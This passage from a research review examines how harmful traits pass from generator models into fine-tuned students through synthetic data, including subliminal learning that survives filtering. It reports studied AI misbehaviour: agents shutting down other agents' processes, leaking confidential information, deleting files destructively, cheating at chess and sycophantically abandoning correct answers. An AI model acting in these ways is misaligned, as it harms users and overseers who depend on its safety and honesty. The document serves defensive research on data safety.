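A general instruction dataset could have a much better ratio of safety examples to unsafe ones. If 0.3 percent of a million examples are unsafe and 3 percent are good safety examples, the ratio is ten to one. The safety examples would then probably outweigh the unsafe ones' effect on refusals, though no test here used this mixture.

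The quality of the safety examples matters more than their number. The full GR-SAP method has a guard model find the unsafe responses among the self-written safety examples, then revises them into safe ones. Fang and colleagues compared this with two public safety datasets, again at 10 percent of the mix. These are the average rates of harmful responses after fine-tuning on five ordinary tasks:

| Student | No safety data | GR-SAP | Aegis2.0 | BeaverTails |
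| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 | 0.95% | 0.50% | 2.53% | 14.01% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 0.58% | 3.62% | 31.60% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 10.70% | 11.78% | 42.21% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 13.68% | 12.81% | 43.42% |

GR-SAP helped all four student models, but BeaverTails made three of them much worse, which Fang and colleagues attribute to low-quality or noisy examples. A developer who adds a public safety dataset without checking its responses could introduce far more harm than remained in the generated data.

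Revising the unsafe responses also worked much better than deleting them, with Llama 3's rate at 0.58 percent after revision and 4.99 percent after deletion. The revised responses show the model how to handle exactly the requests it got wrong. Part of the gain may come from the sampling, because Fang and colleagues drew half of the safety examples from these difficult cases when they could. They also used a guard model both to find the unsafe responses and to score the students, so the results may leave out harms that guard models tend to miss.

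More safety data didn't always make a model safer. When the share of safety data rose from 10 to 30 percent, Llama 3 trained on word problems gave unsafe responses to 8.07 percent of one set of adversarial prompts, up from 0.86 percent. Fang and colleagues suspect that the extra data adds noise.

Accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point, but Mistral lost about nine points on a test of pronouns and four on medical exam questions. These tests don't measure over-refusal, which was the main drawback Bianchi and colleagues found. Training on refusals that give reasons and on harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones can reduce over-refusal.

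Correct answers are a better remedy for wrong advice than refusals, because the student should still answer ordinary medical questions. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which nearly eliminated the broad misalignment. Training on correct health advice reduced it almost as much, but the resulting model still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

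Good data from another field can therefore suppress the broad misalignment while leaving more of the original errors in place. It may also leave some of the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 good chat examples, and the models still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the insecure code. To fix wrong doses, a developer probably needs correct answers about doses. Rewriting the wrong answers might work as well as revising unsafe responses did in GR-SAP, but a guard model can't supply the right dose.

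## Harmful traits that pass on through data that looks harmless

A student model can pick up a trait of its generator from data with no visible connection to that trait, which researchers call subliminal learning. The text then contains no visible error for a developer to rewrite, as it would with a wrong dose. Unlike emergent misalignment, subliminal learning doesn't require any bad answers in the training data. Many experiments have produced the effect, but in most of them researchers deliberately gave the generator an unusual trait, so it is less clear how often the effect occurs with ordinary instruction data.

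### The original experiments

Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. They told a model in its system prompt that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Broadly misaligned generators also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations.

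Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, point out that this is a special case of context distillation. The process that trains safety rules into a student model can therefore also train in an unwanted instruction.

It is less obvious why numbers should carry a liking for owls. Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough training step on the generator's output moves the student toward the generator, whatever the output is about. Suppose both models start from the same parameters, and the trait shifts the generator's parameters by a small amount d. If the student takes one small step s to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the generator's, then approximately

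s · d ∝ average of |J d|²

where J measures how the outputs on a training prompt change with the parameters, so J d is the difference that the trait makes to those outputs. A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the trait. A student that starts from different parameters has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds.

In the original experiments, the owl preference passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note in *Beyond Owls* (2026). Tang, Anand and Paulo later found exceptions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), for which they trained thousands of small student models on number sequences. When generator and student were the same model, 97 percent of the students ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student, and the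 median increase was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, the share was 19 percent and the median increase was under one percentage point. A shared base therefore isn't necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger.

The effect also depends on how the developer trains the student. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it under full fine-tuning, though in a much smaller model, so training all the weights isn't dependable protection.

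### Paraphrases with the same meaning

Number lists are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was and discarded any that scored 0.95 or lower out of 1. Keyword filters removed mentions of the animal. A third model rechecked samples of the dolphin and eagle data and rejected only about 2 percent.

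They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases and asked it about its favorite animal. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, from a student that trained on paraphrases by a generator with no such instruction:

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences critical of the animal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | – |
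| Elephant | +2.6 | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 | – |

For the last column, the generator paraphrased sentences that insulted its favorite animal, and the student still came to like the animal more. Frequent mentions of dolphins or eagles can't explain this, because the same insults had no significant effect when the neutral generator paraphrased them.

The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and people did not systematically check the paraphrases. A liking for dolphins is also harmless. The experiment is still good evidence that a student model can learn a preference from a text's wording, even when the text's meaning is unrelated to that preference or opposes it.

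### Agent data with the harmful actions removed

Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested a more worrying kind of behavior. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of an agent using tools, some of which included harmful steps such as shutting down another agent's process. In a second version of the dataset, Gemini removed every harmful step. Dixit also had Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write records that were harmless from the start. After fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on each dataset, Dixit measured how often it leaked confidential information in a test scenario:

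| Training data | Leaked information |
| --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, by Claude | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful steps included | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference, and the rate still rose by 20 points with the filtered data. However, it also rose by about 11 points with Gemini data that never had any harmful steps. Some of that 11-point rise may be the general loss of caution that harmless fine-tuning often causes. The 9-point difference between the two rises is the better estimate of the harmful prompt's effect after filtering.

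The rates come from a single prompt for one student model, and rewording the scenario could change them. Tests found no scheming in any of the models, so the change was fairly narrow. The generator and the student came from different model families, which suggests that agent records carry more than the subtle statistical traces in number lists.

A second agent experiment had a similar result. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a generator to delete files and accounts even when it had less destructive options. The student model trained only on safe tasks, with every record that mentioned deletion removed. It then chose a destructive action first in 35.5 percent of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the rate ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 percent across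 three training runs. Having a language model audit the examples as well did not prevent the transfer.

### Whether ordinary generators have such traits

In most of these experiments, researchers used a prompt or extra training to give the generator its trait. An ordinary aligned model may have no comparable trait to pass on, and the control groups support this:

- Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, trained five models on data from neutral generators. The probability of naming a given animal changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on average.
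- Dubiński and colleagues trained students on numbers from a generator that they had steered to cheat at chess. These students tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Students of the unmodified generator did so in at most 7.3 percent.
- In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), data from an unmodified generator reduced social bias in the student or left it almost unchanged.

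But at least one fault of ordinary models can spread this way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. This rate rose from 12 to 32 percent during the preference training of OLMo 3, an open model, though nobody had planted the trait. For about half of the preference data, the developers had used Qwen3-32B to write the "chosen" responses and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B to write the "rejected" ones. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

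The data contained no clear examples of giving in. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on these pairs, the trained model's rate fell to 0.6 percent, strong evidence that the difference between the two generators caused the change. Plain fine-tuning on the chosen responses produced less than half the increase. Ordinary instruction tuning therefore seems to carry less of this risk than preference training, but still some.

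The risk from a typical instruction dataset is probably that it passes on a mild version of its generator's faults. The risk is more serious if the generator had a harmful prompt or was badly fine-tuned before it wrote the data.

### Why reading the examples doesn't help

Reading a larger sample can help reviewers find rare unsafe examples, but data that passes on a harmful trait may contain none. Blank and colleagues used a method that had worked on another unwanted behavior to identify the training pairs most responsible for the sycophancy, but removing the top 60,000 pairs did not reduce it.

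An automated search of a whole dataset can sometimes find a hidden trait. Hu and colleagues search for the system prompt that makes a dataset's responses most likely. On lists of numbers generated by models that loved a particular animal, the recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The method also worked on data that had not changed the student model trained on it. However, they tried it only on datasets built to carry a trait. In a real dataset with many weaker influences, a single recovered prompt might reflect only the strongest one.

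### Testing the generator

Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the generator directly for unwanted traits, but did not try it. The best support for this idea comes from the sycophancy study, in which a measure based on the generators' own sycophancy rates explained 76 percent of the variation in the students' rates across 15 pairs of generators. A developer could have predicted much of this variation before training any students. That result covers one trait, in preference training, with students of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

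However, Tang and colleagues found that generators with about the same test score for a preference could pass on quite different amounts of it, depending on how their own training documents had expressed the preference.

The test should also use the prompts from the actual pipeline. Gemini produced both the harmless and the harmful agent data in Dixit's experiment, so testing Gemini under its default settings could not have distinguished the two datasets.

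### Testing the student

Testing the student model has the most direct support of these checks because it measures the outcome that matters, whatever the cause. Researchers found all the effects above this way, but they knew which trait to look for, and a developer usually doesn't. In Dixit's experiment, scores on broad safety benchmarks fell by similar amounts for all the fine-tuned models, and only the specific test for leaking showed a difference between them.

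Test results can also depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a generator with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. In one setting, the student named the wolf in 50 percent of answers when the test used the same prompt, 20 percent with a ChatGPT prompt and 13 percent with no system prompt. Developers should therefore test with both the system prompt from training and the one they plan to deploy. Yanagisawa and colleagues observed that traits can also appear and fade during training, so a developer who releases an earlier version of the student should test that version.

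Researchers have early methods for finding an unknown trait. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one generator. A trait of the generator should change the weights in much the same way every time, while useful skills change them by different amounts. The method looks for the most consistent change and exaggerates it so that a person can see its effect on the model's answers. It has been demonstrated only on animal preferences, and it always returns some change, even if there is no trait to find. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes reading a trait from the student's weight changes without the training data.

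If a test finds a problem, changing the training may work better than filtering the data. Yanagisawa and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model, which was strongest early in training. When students trained on biased math solutions, the penalty cut the average rise in the animal preference from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points, and the students kept nearly all of their gains in math. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and Fan, 2026) describes a method that cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55 to 6.45 percent, but using it requires knowing which trait to suppress.

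### Recording where the data came from

The case for recording a dataset's origin is more indirect. Traits pass on most strongly between models with the same base, so a developer who knows the generator can judge the risk or choose a different one. Magpie-Air, for example, came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a developer might well use it to train another version of Llama 3. (Llama 3 picked up fewer traits than most of the models that Yanagisawa and colleagues tested.)

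Knowing the generator also makes a dataset easier to check. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) compared the average meaning of a dataset's answers with that of clean answers to the same prompts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic of a hidden bias when the clean answers came from the same generator, and 0.46 when the generator was treated as unknown and the clean answers came from other models. Every example in the datasets came from a biased generator, so both scores would probably be lower for a mixture such as Tulu.

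None of these studies tested whether keeping records prevents harm, and records can be wrong or incomplete. But they take little effort to keep, and they should include the generation prompt and any filtering as well as the model's name. Someone who downloaded Dixit's filtered dataset would find no harmful actions in it, so a note about the original prompt might be the only warning.
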